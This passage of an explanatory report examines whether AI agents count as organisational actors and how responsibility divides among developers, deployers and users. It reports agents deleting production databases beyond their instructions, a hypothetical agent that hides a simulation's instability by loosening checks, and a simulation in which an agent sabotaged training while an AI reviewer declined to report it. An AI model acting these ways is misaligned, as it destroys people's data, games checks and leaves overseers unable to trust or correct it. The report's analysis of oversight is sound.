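# Whether an AI system is an organisational actor, and how responsibility divides between developers, deployers and the model

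## What it means to call an AI system an actor, and who else is involved

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that let it take actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, as well as produce text. When one of those actions does harm, the usual candidates for responsibility are the company that trained the model, the organisation that deployed it and the person who typed the instruction. But people also describe the AI system as they would a member of staff, saying that it "decided" or "went rogue". Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether talking this way makes it easier or harder to work out who is responsible.

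An invented case illustrates the disagreement. Firm A trains a large language model and sells access to it. Firm B builds an office agent on that model. B connects the model to its email and shared drive, and gives the agent permission to read, move and delete files without asking anyone. To free some space, an employee of B types "clear out the old client folders". The agent lists the folders, sorts them by date and deletes every one that nobody has opened for two years. One held the only copy of records that a customer still needed.

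Here A is the developer, B is the deployer and the employee is the user. The model is what A trained. The AI agent is the model together with the tools and permissions that B attached to it. The difference matters because, without permission to delete, the same model could only have suggested which folders to remove.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, says the deletion took a single call to its cloud provider, Railway.

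### Developer, deployer and user

This report takes its names for the parties, with small changes, from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023. The developer trains the model and so broadly sets its capabilities and behaviour. The deployer builds and runs the larger system around the model, including writing its standing instructions and connecting its tools. The user starts a particular session and gives it a goal. One company can hold two of these positions. Companies can also share a position, as A and B would have shared the developer's if B had trained A's model further on B's own documents.

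The EU's AI Act defines similar parties in law. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online text of the Act, defines a "provider" as a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and markets it, or puts the system into service, under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so B, which assembled the office agent for itself, would probably be both the agent's provider and its deployer, with A as the provider of the underlying model. Every party in these definitions is a person, a company, a public authority or some other body. The Act also defines an AI system, as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", but this autonomy does not make it a party.

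In the Act, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and several others. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses the word more narrowly, for businesses that build on Anthropic's programming interface, which are roughly the deployers. The constitution lists Anthropic, operators and users as the three "principals" for the model to help.

A and B are separate firms in the example because the company that sells an agent often did not train the model inside it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). To enter the index, a system had to work with little oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, change things in its environment through tools, and cope with under-specified instructions. Handling vague instructions is therefore part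 of what makes a product an agent, so the employee who typed "clear out the old client folders" may have been less careless than it seems.

### What "the model is an actor" can mean

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in that intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Suppose somebody at B writes the same about the office agent, and adds that the model was the actor in the affair. This could mean any of the following:

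- The model caused the deletion, or selected it from the actions open to it.
- The model holds a role in B, as a records clerk does.
- The model can deserve blame for the deletion, or owe the customer compensation.

The claim about selection is hard to deny. The employee named no folder, and nobody at A or B picked one. The folder was deleted because the model's output included a command to delete it. Accepting this does not require a view about minds. Staufer and colleagues also use words like "choose", and explain in a footnote that they mean computational processes and attribute no human-like intention or consciousness to them.

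Roles are harder to judge, because AI agents do have something like them. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, observes that designers speak of manager agents and reviewer agents, and argues that the likeness to human organisation is only partial. A reviewer agent reviews because a prompt, a tool permission and a validation rule make it do so, and it belongs to no profession and has no job to lose. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, draw on the philosopher John Searle to argue that answering for something is a position an institution has to grant, much like a seat on a company's board. Someone can know everything about running the company and still not be a director until its rules make them one. Institutions grant the position of answering for conduct to those they expect to be able to fill it.

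Firms increasingly brand agents as "AI employees", according to *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). B could likewise name its agent "Records Clerk" and put it on the organisation chart. The agent would then have a clerk's title and tasks, but on Nguyen and colleagues' account it would still lack part of the job, which is having to answer for how it did the work.

The claim about blame and compensation conflates legal and moral agency, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) distinguishes. Legal agency is the ability to create or alter rights and duties by acting, while moral agency concerns intention and inner motive. A company has legal agency, but philosophers still disagree about whether it has moral agency. Legal personhood also doesn't confer every legal power. A newborn child, for example, is a legal person but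 cannot enter into a contract. So someone could hold both that the law might one day make an AI system owe money and that no AI system could ever deserve blame.

One can accept, then, that the model selected the deletion and still reject everything else on the list. People already think this way about animals. A dog that gets into a field and kills a sheep chose that sheep, but it has no official role and owes the farmer nothing. It is a mistake to treat evidence of selection, such as a log showing that the model issued the command, as evidence of a role or of guilt.

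DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, warns against talking after a failure "as if the model itself was the organizational actor". The phrase is ambiguous, because an organisational actor can be someone who holds a role inside an organisation or the organisation itself. Bovens (2007) uses the second sense when writing of "the organisation as actor" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of how public bodies in the EU answer for their conduct. A court that cannot work out which official did what can turn to the agency as a unit.

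Philosophers also dispute that idea. Peter French argued, as Fourie recounts, that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of many people into the corporation's own decision, and Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members. The argument over AI agents concerns whether the agent's relation to B is like that of an employee or that of the filing system. It does not depend on whether French or Velasquez is right, since B can be sued either way.

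### Causal, role, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "actor". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where A means any actor, not firm A. Drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, it distinguishes causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. It counts AI systems as actors, alongside individual people and institutions, but in its framework an AI system can only be a cause and have tasks, and has no moral or legal duties.

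An actor is causally responsible for what happened if it was *a* cause, even if it was not the main one. One suggested test is whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. For the lost records, one such set contains A's release of a model that deletes without checking, B's grant of permission to delete, the lack of an approval step, the employee's instruction, the model's selection of that folder and the absence of a second copy. If any one of these were removed and the others left in place, the records would have survived, so each is a cause. "The model destroyed the records" and "B destroyed the records" can therefore both be true.

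Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The agent's task was to clear the folders. The employee had to do their job with reasonable care, and B presumably had a contractual duty to keep the customer's records safe. A had whatever duties its contract with B and the general law placed on it. One of Porter and colleagues' criteria for assigning a role well is that the task should be clear and practically achievable. "Old client folders" is unclear because it could mean folders for former clients or folders that nobody has opened lately.

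In their account, moral responsibility has two layers. An outcome is attributable to an actor who was a cause of it, could practically have done otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. The actor is morally accountable, in the sense of deserving blame or resentment, if it also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The employee's responsibility depends largely on whether she knew that the agent could delete files for good without asking. It also depends on what she could control. In their example of a fatal collision at sea, a remote operator who has lost the connection to an uncrewed ship is not morally responsible for failing to steer it, but might be for failing to raise an alarm. Similarly, the employee deserves no blame for failing to stop a deletion that ran in seconds, though she might for not checking beforehand what the agent would count as old.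 B's managers could have withheld the permission they granted, and A's engineers could probably foresee that some customer would grant it.

Porter and colleagues exclude the model from moral responsibility because it is "non-voluntary", meaning it cannot choose not to act as it does. This seems the most disputable step in the framework. A model may well act differently when given the same instruction twice, and some philosophers would say that people do not control the causes of their choices either. But they state this assumption explicitly, and someone who rejects it can still use the four senses of responsibility.

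Legal liability has stricter conditions. Crimes generally require a prohibited act together with intention, knowledge or recklessness, and nothing in the example suggests any of these three. To prove negligence, the customer would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss fell within the scope of the duty. The customer could also sue B under their contract. The customer has no contract with A, so would have to prove negligence or bring a claim for a defective product.

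If the employee was negligent, B might also face vicarious liability, which is liability for another's wrongful act because of one's relationship to them. It is less clear that this doctrine can cover the model's part in the deletion, because it requires a wrongdoer, and something without legal duties cannot breach one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more directly that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the duty has to sit elsewhere, and a court is likely to treat the agent as the deployer's instrument.

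These senses build on one another. Liability and moral attributability both require having caused the loss, and a breach of duty requires a duty. None of these conditions is sufficient on its own. An investigator who proves from the logs that the model selected the folder has established part of what caused the loss, but must still determine who had which duties and who failed to meet them.

### Accountability and liability

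Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Either can exist without the other. If B's insurer pays the customer and nobody at B explains what happened, B has met a liability without giving an account. If the employee explains herself to her manager and receives a warning, she has been accountable even though she owes the customer nothing.

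Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to AI systems, asking whether a forum can get information from the system about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. Kun answers that in too many cases today it cannot. Agents that run on language models complicate this a little because they can answer questions about their actions. In the headline of the Live Science report, the PocketOS agent confesses, and B could likewise ask its office agent why it deleted the folder and get a fluent reply. But the reply might not describe what led to the deletion. B can also cut the agent's permissions or switch it off, but it is doubtful that either would be a consequence for the agent in the way that a warning is for the employee.

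### Four positions

Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, and that an AI system alone will not do. That leaves open which one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies in which agents destroyed files among other things, raises the question of whether it should be the owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation, and does not settle it. On the place of the model itself, there are four main positions:

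- On the component view, the model is a part of B's deployment, and B answers for what it does.
- On the functional view, which *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) defends, some AI systems are actors because other institutions already have to treat them as sources of decisions, whether or not they have agency in any deeper sense.
- A third view is that the model itself could bear duties or sanctions, an option that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) connects with autonomous agents that may have no human operator.
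- Others hold that the model really does act, and that the law should make somebody else answer for the act, much as an employer answers for an employee.

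## The view that the deployer answers and the model is a component

Of the four positions, the component view is the closest to how people already treat machinery. When a lift falls, its owner, its maker and the firm that serviced it may all have to answer for it, but nobody holds the lift responsible. An AI agent differs from a lift because it selects actions, so a defender of the view has to explain why selecting actions does not make the agent responsible. DeBardeleben, at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a detailed recent explanation, developed for agents that run jobs on scientific supercomputers. Earlier writers on robots and computer ethics reached similar conclusions with different arguments.

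### What delegation to people relies on

DeBardeleben begins with how organisations trust people. An organisation that gives an employee access to a critical system relies partly on her good character and partly on her knowing that she could lose her job or professional standing if she misuses it. This pressure is often weak and sometimes unfair, and people who feel it still make mistakes and break rules, but she is aware of it when she decides what to do. Confidence in a pilot likewise rests partly on the institutions that train pilots and investigate accidents.

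Engineers can retrain a model, remove its tools or switch it off. DeBardeleben counts these as important controls, but none of them gives the model anything to lose while it is selecting an action. If the action turns out badly, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around the model, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls accountability asymmetry. The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* fit this description. Both people and agents often treated an agent's owner as the responsible party, but the agents did not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner.

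DeBardeleben's main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It can read the error output, change the settings and submit the run again. Suppose the run failed because the simulated system really is unstable, which the scientists need to know. The agent can still make the run finish in several ways, each of which hides the evidence of that instability. It can add numerical damping, which smooths the instability away. It can loosen the convergence tolerance, which is how closely successive approximations must agree before the program accepts an answer. Or it can drop the diagnostic that checks whether quantities such as energy stay constant when they should.

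A scientist who knowingly loosened a check to make a run look successful would know that she might be held responsible for it. The agent might also foresee what the looser tolerance would conceal, since planning involves predicting effects. But it could still make the change if the deployment rewarded finishing the job strongly enough. Foreseeing a bad result is a competence, and better foresight can even help an agent with the wrong objective find a neater shortcut.

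One could object that fear of consequences isn't the main reason people behave well. A clerk who retires tomorrow has little to fear and will usually still leave the files alone. Training might give a model habits at least as steady as hers. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, and expects many AI systems to outperform many people. So the asymmetry shows that a manager who gives an agent an employee's access needs to replace one of the safeguards that made that access reasonable, not that agents are more dangerous than employees.

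The asymmetry shows only that the model is a poor candidate to answer. To conclude that the deployer should answer, we need the further premise that the deployer has control. Organisations decide whether to deploy an agent, how much authority to give it, what records to keep and which risks to accept. As DeBardeleben puts it, "The deployer owns the deployment; the model is a component inside it". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also supports the premise in its critique of the EU's AI Act. It argues that what an agent does, and so the risk it poses, depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions, and that a law focused mainly on models and systems as separate technical objects can miss these factors.

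Deployers may have little control over their agents in practice. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators argue that the deployer should bear responsibility rather than the company that sold the model, but practitioners struggle to maintain human oversight of every agent and decision. Some fear that agents will keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them. This difficulty is a better reason to run fewer agents, or give them less access, than to excuse the deployer, who chose how many to run.

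### Four safeguards that do different work

DeBardeleben's table separates four of the reasons people call an AI deployment trustworthy. Alignment here means training and steering a model so that it behaves as people intend. Structural trust means limiting what the agent may do and making its important actions reviewable and reversible. The version of the table below applies all four to the simulation.

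| Safeguard | What it acts on | In the simulation | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | The model tends to report an instability instead of hiding it | Gives the model no stake in the outcome |
| Accountability | The human actor | A scientist knows that a hidden failure could damage her career | Does not carry over to a model with no career |
| Liability | The deployer or vendor | The laboratory has a reason to prevent and repair bad results | Affects the model only through choices about deployment |
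| Structural trust | The operating set-up | The agent can propose a looser tolerance but cannot approve it | Does not make the model a responsible member of the organisation |

One safeguard does not guarantee another. A model can be well aligned without being accountable to anyone, and a company can be liable for an action that nothing deterred the model from selecting. DeBardeleben cites Anthropic's June 2026 release of its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour but still offered Mythos, the less restricted model, only through a trusted-access programme, because the model's hacking abilities could do serious damage.

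DeBardeleben proposes giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, keeping its changes reversible, and having a separate process review risky actions before they are carried out. The reviewer needs a different task or independent information, because running the same prompt twice is likely to repeat the same mistake. An agent that can alter inputs and submit jobs needs much more of these safeguards than a read-only assistant that summarises logs.

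### Owned machines and human intentions

The idea that people should answer for the machines they build and use is older than language-model agents. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that robots should not be legally or morally responsible for what they do. She uses "slaves" to mean servants one owns, not people one owns. She reasons that people design, build, own and operate robots, and set their goals either directly or by deciding how they will learn, so responsibility should work as it does for any other tool. The operator is ordinarily at fault for damage, but the manufacturer may be if the tool was badly made.

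Bryson's "robots" include digital assistants, and she is willing to call a robot "an agent, an actor" because it perceives things and changes the world. But she objects to inferring from this that it is responsible.

She also compares blaming a robot to blaming the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a US-run prison in Iraq, on a few "bad apples" among the privates. Some privates may well have been culpable, but ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that created the conditions they worked in. The comparison shows that an inquiry shouldn't end with whoever stood closest to the harm. It doesn't show that only one party can ever be to blame, since a private can be guilty alongside his commanders.

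In her other example, which involves no blame, a train fails to make its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday, and nobody is there to apologise or to call a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. By replacing staff with machines, the railway has reduced its responsibility for service to what a machine can do. An office that let its agent handle complaints about lost files could reduce its responsibility in the same way without ever blaming the agent.

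In a 2016 addition to *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), Bryson agrees that nobody should own a robot that could suffer or had interests of its own, and concludes that people should not manufacture one. She argues in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that societies choose the moral place of AI rather than discover it. Her position is thus partly advice to builders, and would need revision if they ignored it.

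Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, relied on a theory of action instead of on ownership. On the standard philosophical account, as she sets it out, an action has five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The inner states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

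Johnson thinks that computers easily meet the last four conditions. The office agent would too. It issued a command, its internal processing caused the command, the folder disappeared and a customer suffered. In her view a computer fails the first condition because it has no mental states, and even if someone called its inner states mental, it would have no intention arising from freedom.

This is the weakest part of Johnson's case. Some computer systems are not fully predictable, and a critic might ask why that doesn't amount to freedom. She replies that there is no way of knowing whether this unpredictability resembles human freedom, which she admits is mysterious. That would justify suspending judgement, but not her conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents.

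The rest of Johnson's argument supports the component view without it. Designers build artefacts that are ready to behave in certain ways, and users set that behaviour off. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better methods as it goes. After a while, its designer and user may not know exactly how it works. Johnson answers that they took a risk by releasing something they did not fully understand. An agent's unpredictability is then a reason for its deployer to have been more careful.

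Johnson's account gives the machine moral importance, which a simple tool view does not. She wants moral evaluation to cover designer, artefact and user together. This partly answers a complaint that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* attributes to several philosophers, including Peter-Paul Verbeek. They object that the usual ideas of responsibility overlook technologies' role as "active mediators" that shape what people perceive and do. A search engine's ranking, for example, affects what its users see. A component can be active in this sense, and worth criticising, without being able to answer for anything.

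### What "the AI did it" can hide

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who led AI ethics teams at Accenture and Twitter, uses the term "moral outsourcing" for language that treats technology as if it decided, thought or felt. She says in an interview for P&G Signal's *Human Intelligence at the Core* (2023) that she coined the term in a talk some years earlier. According to the notes to her appearance on the podcast Future Around & Find Out, people use such language to blame technology for human decisions. Her examples there are layoffs and refusals of medical cover.

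She applies the idea to agents in another interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Killing Free Will*. Headlines say an AI model erased a company's database, but for almost any other product they would say the product had failed. She says nobody would write that a server deleted data by spontaneously combusting.

These cases are not quite alike. When a company lays people off and blames AI, a manager chose the layoffs, and "outsourcing" is an exact description of how the blame was shifted. When an agent deletes a database, possibly no one chose the deletion, although people chose the agent's permissions, the lack of a confirmation step and the decision to deploy it. Chowdhury's point still holds for the agent, but the decisions missing from the headline were made earlier, and finding them takes some investigation.

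Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, attribute some of the confusion about responsibility to the word "autonomous". Computer scientists use it for a system that carries out operations without a prompt at each step. Moral philosophers who follow Kant use it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law, that is, to act on principles it has thought about and endorsed. Current AI systems can have the first kind of autonomy but, according to Medsker and Virmani, never the second. Confusing the two can make "autonomous behaviour" sound like a complete explanation of a failure. If a machine deletes a production environment, they write, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment.

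Few people who write incident reports use "autonomous" in Kant's sense. But when they establish that an agent acted without step-by-step instructions, readers often conclude that nobody else had much to do with it. Writers can prevent this by replacing the word with its engineering meaning. If they write "the agent could delete files without asking anyone" instead of "the agent acted autonomously", the obvious next question is who set it up that way.

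The distinction matters only for moral blame, though. An AI system's lack of Kantian autonomy doesn't rule out giving it a legal duty.

Explanations of the PocketOS deletion pointed to both the agent's decision and the systems around it. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the founder wrote that the agent had encountered a credential mismatch and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Jake Cooper, the chief executive of the cloud provider Railway, referred to a "rogue customer AI", but also said that the agent held a token with full permissions and had called an old interface that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. Engineers could use only the second part of his explanation. Railway added the delay to the old interface and restored the data. Diallo, in *AI didn't delete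 your database, you did*, a blog post replying to the founder, asks why an interface that could delete an entire production database existed in the first place.

### Whether liability is enough

DeBardeleben raises the obvious objection that nobody tries to make an autopilot or a medical device accountable. The law holds firms responsible for how they design and use such things, so perhaps it is enough to do the same for agents.

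DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, and that the component view depends on it, but denies that it makes controls before the action unnecessary. Liability gives the laboratory a reason to prevent bad runs, but it doesn't stop the agent from switching off the diagnostic on a particular night. "Who pays after failure" is a separate question from what keeps a doubtful action from going through. Liability matters mainly in the postmortem unless the organisation has responded to it beforehand by setting up permissions, reviews and records.

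A lawyer might answer that liability is supposed to produce these controls, since a firm that expects to pay for harm will install them without anyone having to argue for them separately. That seems right, but liability only gives the firm a motive, which can be too weak. A firm may underestimate the risk, expect that victims will struggle to prove their case, or be too small to pay for the harm it could do.

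Recent incidents suggest that the motive is often too weak. After an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted data from a production database in 2025, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan, as Fortune (2025) reported. Railway extended its delay on deletions to an interface that lacked one only after the PocketOS agent had found that interface. These were all ordinary measures, but the prospect of paying damages or losing customers had not been enough to get them in place earlier.

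DeBardeleben also concedes that there is force in the complaint that the proposal merely renames ordinary operational safety, since the controls themselves are ordinary. But more depends on them when a deployer replaces a person with an agent, because the deployer no longer has that person's fear of consequences as a backstop.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) presents a harder challenge, arguing that holding people accountable can solve only a small share of the problems that agents will cause. Even if the people who make and use an agent take due care, it may pursue goals in ways they could not predict. In that case they may not have been negligent, and a rule that depends on negligence would not hold them responsible. But a deployer can limit an agent's permissions without predicting its goals. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whatever goal it is pursuing. The challenge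 is strongest for agents that need wide permissions to be useful, because the deployer cannot remove the dangerous ability without making the product useless.

### Whether investigators would still study the model

Another worry is that calling the model a "component" might lead investigators to examine only the permissions and not ask why the model did what it did.

Amazon took this view of an outage at its cloud business in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that the outage followed a decision by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to delete and re-create an environment. Amazon disputes the report in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production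 systems.

Amazon may be right about the access controls. But if the newspaper's account is correct, they don't fully explain why the agent started again from scratch when an engineer with the same excessive access might have made a small repair. Saying "any tool could have done it" doesn't address how likely that was.

Trent (2026) goes further in the same direction in *Don't Blame the Bot*, arguing that when an agent selects an unsafe method, the failure lies upstream, in problems such as vague goals, missing constraints, excessive permissions, inadequate testing and the absence of an owner. These are sensible things for a deployer to check, but the list leaves out the model's training, so a developer would learn little from it about what to fix.

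Treating a model as a component is compatible with examining it closely. Investigators take apart an engine that fails in flight, though they don't hold it morally responsible. Bryson's rule requires the same kind of work, because nobody can divide fault between operator and maker without finding out whether the tool was defective. Johnson thinks that how a system is poised to behave makes a moral difference, which is another reason to examine it.

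To choose a reviewer well under DeBardeleben's remedy, the deployer also has to know what both the agent and the reviewing model tend to do. In simulated deployments run by Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge that reviewed the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A deployer who had installed that judge as a separate reviewer would, in effect, have had no check on the agent.

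DeBardeleben describes this experiment with words for an actor, such as "opposed" and "objection", and it is hard to see how else to describe it briefly. Banning all such language would therefore be impractical and would probably make the research worse. The component view requires only that a description of what the model tends to do never replace an account of who gave it the power to do it. DeBardeleben's complaint about the phrase "went rogue", made about the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is consistent with this narrower rule.

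It is harder to establish that a model is defective than that an engine is. Investigators can check an engine against its specification, but no specification defined "old" for the office agent. Deleting folders that nobody had opened for two years was a poor reading of the instruction, but not an absurd one. It is unclear whether a model that reads instructions this way is defective or simply unsuited to working without review, and that uncertainty affects how much of the loss Firm A should bear.

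### What the view implies for the deleted folder

On the component view, Firm B answers to the customer because it set the agent's permissions and did not back up the records. Firm B can take up the vague instruction with its employee. Firm A may also bear some responsibility if its model was defective.

The log showing that the model picked the folder is still useful. B should read it closely and should probably send it to A, because an agent that treats unopened records as unwanted will do the same for other customers.

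Several simple measures would have saved the records. Trent suggests replacing an instruction like "clean up the environment" with one that names the data, sets an age limit, excludes backups and tells the agent to stop and ask if there are more records than expected. Following DeBardeleben, B could have had the agent list the folders and asked someone who knew the customers to approve the list. A delay on deletions, like Railway's, would have left time for someone to notice. B can truthfully tell the customer that the agent chose the folder, but it would still have to explain why an agent could erase the only copy of a record before anyone had looked.

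## The view that some AI systems are actors in function

People who hold the component view mostly look at an AI agent from the position of the firm that set it up. The firm's customers, by contrast, cannot change the agent's permissions and have to bear the consequences of whatever it does. Defenders of the functional view think this is reason enough to call some AI systems actors, whether or not those systems have minds or could ever deserve blame.

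### A fourth societal actor

The most ambitious recent version of the view is *The Digital Gorilla* (February 2026), by M. Alejandra Parra-Orlandoni, Roxanne Schnyder and Christopher Mallet, a senior fellow and two graduate students at Harvard. They argue that some AI systems now belong beside people, the state and enterprises as a fourth actor in society. The title refers to the proverbial 800-pound gorilla, which is so powerful that everyone else has to make room for it.

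Proponents of this view describe their claim as functional, not ontological. It is about what AI systems do and how others have to respond to them, rather than what they are, for example whether they are conscious. The precedent they give is the company. Without first having to establish that a company had a soul, courts and governments began to treat companies as actors because they needed to negotiate with, regulate and sue them.

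They think lawmakers have missed this because of an "analogy trap". Lawmakers can reuse existing rules by classing AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, but each class brings different rules, and the results conflict. They compare this to the treatment of Bitcoin in the United States, which is property for tax purposes and a commodity for the futures regulator. In their reading, the EU's AI Act treats AI systems as products in some places and as infrastructure or intermediaries in others.

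The trap may be less serious than it sounds. A car is a product, a piece of property and a source of pollution, and different laws deal with each aspect without needing a theory of what a car is. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make the better point that in all the analogies, the technology carries out someone else's decisions. That does not describe a system that screens job applicants or freezes bank accounts without a person reviewing each case.

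Under their test, something is an actor if others have to plan around what it does, have to treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or overrule it. A firm meets this test. A market influences people at least as much, but they exclude it because its effects come from many separate participants, and no single body issues a price that people could challenge it over. An AI system is more like a firm in this respect because it has boundaries, such as its algorithms and the setting in which it runs, and produces separate outputs that people can contest one at a time.

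The three-part test would not exclude markets by itself because a baker, for example, has to plan around the price of flour and cannot overrule it. Excluding markets therefore depends largely on the requirement of an identifiable source.

The third part of the test also has different results for different people. In 2020 the UK government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled. Students could not get around their grades, but after a public outcry the government dropped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead. The algorithm therefore passed the whole test for students but failed the third part for ministers. Similarly, the customer could not overrule the office agent, but Firm B could have switched it off at any time. When a deployer says that a system is an actor, this is usually less true for the deployer than for any other party.

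### Agency without a mind

The philosophical basis for this view is older. Johnson required an agent to have mental states, but two years before her paper Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had proposed conditions that do not mention the mind:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
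- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The office agent is interactive, since it read the employee's instruction and the list of folders and acted on both. It is autonomous in this modest sense because it listed the folders, sorted them and chose a cut-off date without a new instruction at each step. This is far weaker than autonomy in Kant's sense, which Medsker and Virmani deny to AI systems.

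Adaptability is harder to judge, because it depends on what the observer can see, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. One of their examples is Menace, a matchbox machine that Donald Michie built to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator picks a move by drawing a bead at random, then removes beads after a loss and adds beads after a draw or a win. Menace's learning isn't visible in a single game, but someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is adaptable. Someone who can look inside the boxes sees only a fixed rule for moving beads, and at that level Menace is no longer an agent.

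The same is largely true of an agent that runs on a language model. Suppose B's agent keeps notes between sessions. An employee who corrects it on Monday may find it more careful on Friday and will reasonably say it has learned, while an engineer at Firm A will see an unchanged model with more notes to read.

One objection is that this definition calls a system an agent only because the observer doesn't know how it works. Floridi and Sanders would reply that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others. That seems right, since the employee's level is more useful for deciding what to entrust to the agent, and the engineer's for repairing it. But it also means that we can't say whether a system is an agent until we know the purpose of the question, which people arguing about an incident seldom state.

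Floridi and Sanders then define a moral agent as one that can cause moral good or evil. A search-and-rescue dog qualifies, even though the search is a game to the dog. They separate being accountable from being responsible. An agent is accountable for a good or bad result if it was the source. To be responsible, and so open to praise or blame, it also needs the right kind of intention. Oedipus didn't know that the man he killed was his father, so he was accountable for killing his father but not responsible for it.

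This definition of accountability requires much less than Bovens's, under which an actor must explain itself to a forum that can impose consequences. Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, the office agent became accountable for the lost records as soon as it deleted them, but under Bovens's it is probably not accountable at all. Some of the apparent disagreement between the functional view and the component view is only about the meaning of "accountable". Bryson, who was willing to call a robot an actor but not to hold it responsible, could accept most of what Floridi and Sanders say about the office agent.

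### How companies came to count as agents

Floridi and Sanders also count organisations as agents, and the functional view borrows heavily from arguments about companies. Peter French makes the best-known of these in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), where he calls a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules its "internal decision structure". Directors may vote for a merger for various private reasons, but if they vote by the rules and in line with company policy, French says that the corporation has acted intentionally.

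A single office agent has no such chart or rules. In the example, B meets French's conditions. If B's rules allow the agent to delete files, the deletion was B's decision, just as it would have been if a clerk with the same authority had deleted them. So French's theory, which people often cite in support of treating AI systems as actors, gives a result here that fits the component view.

A team of agents, with one assigning tasks and another reviewing them, comes closer to having French's decision structure. In 1985, Patricia Werhane imagined a company called Robotron that robots and computers run entirely by themselves. Robotron has all of French's structure, but Werhane concluded that such a structure, even with intentions, is not enough to make something a moral person. Defenders of the functional view can agree with her, since they do not claim that AI systems are moral persons.

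Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, relied less on organisation charts. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on that book and gives three conditions for an agent of any kind:

1. It has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the part of desires or goals.
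3. It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

List thinks that some groups meet these conditions, and that talk of what a firm "wants" is more than shorthand for what its managers want. To explain what firms do, economists need to treat them as having goals. If the best explanation of something's behaviour requires it to have a property, that is a provisional reason to believe it does.

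A group can also reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. Suppose B had left the decision about the folder to three directors instead of an agent. B's policy is to delete a folder only if the customer's contract has ended, the legal retention period has passed and a second copy exists. The directors vote on each condition separately, and the majority decides.

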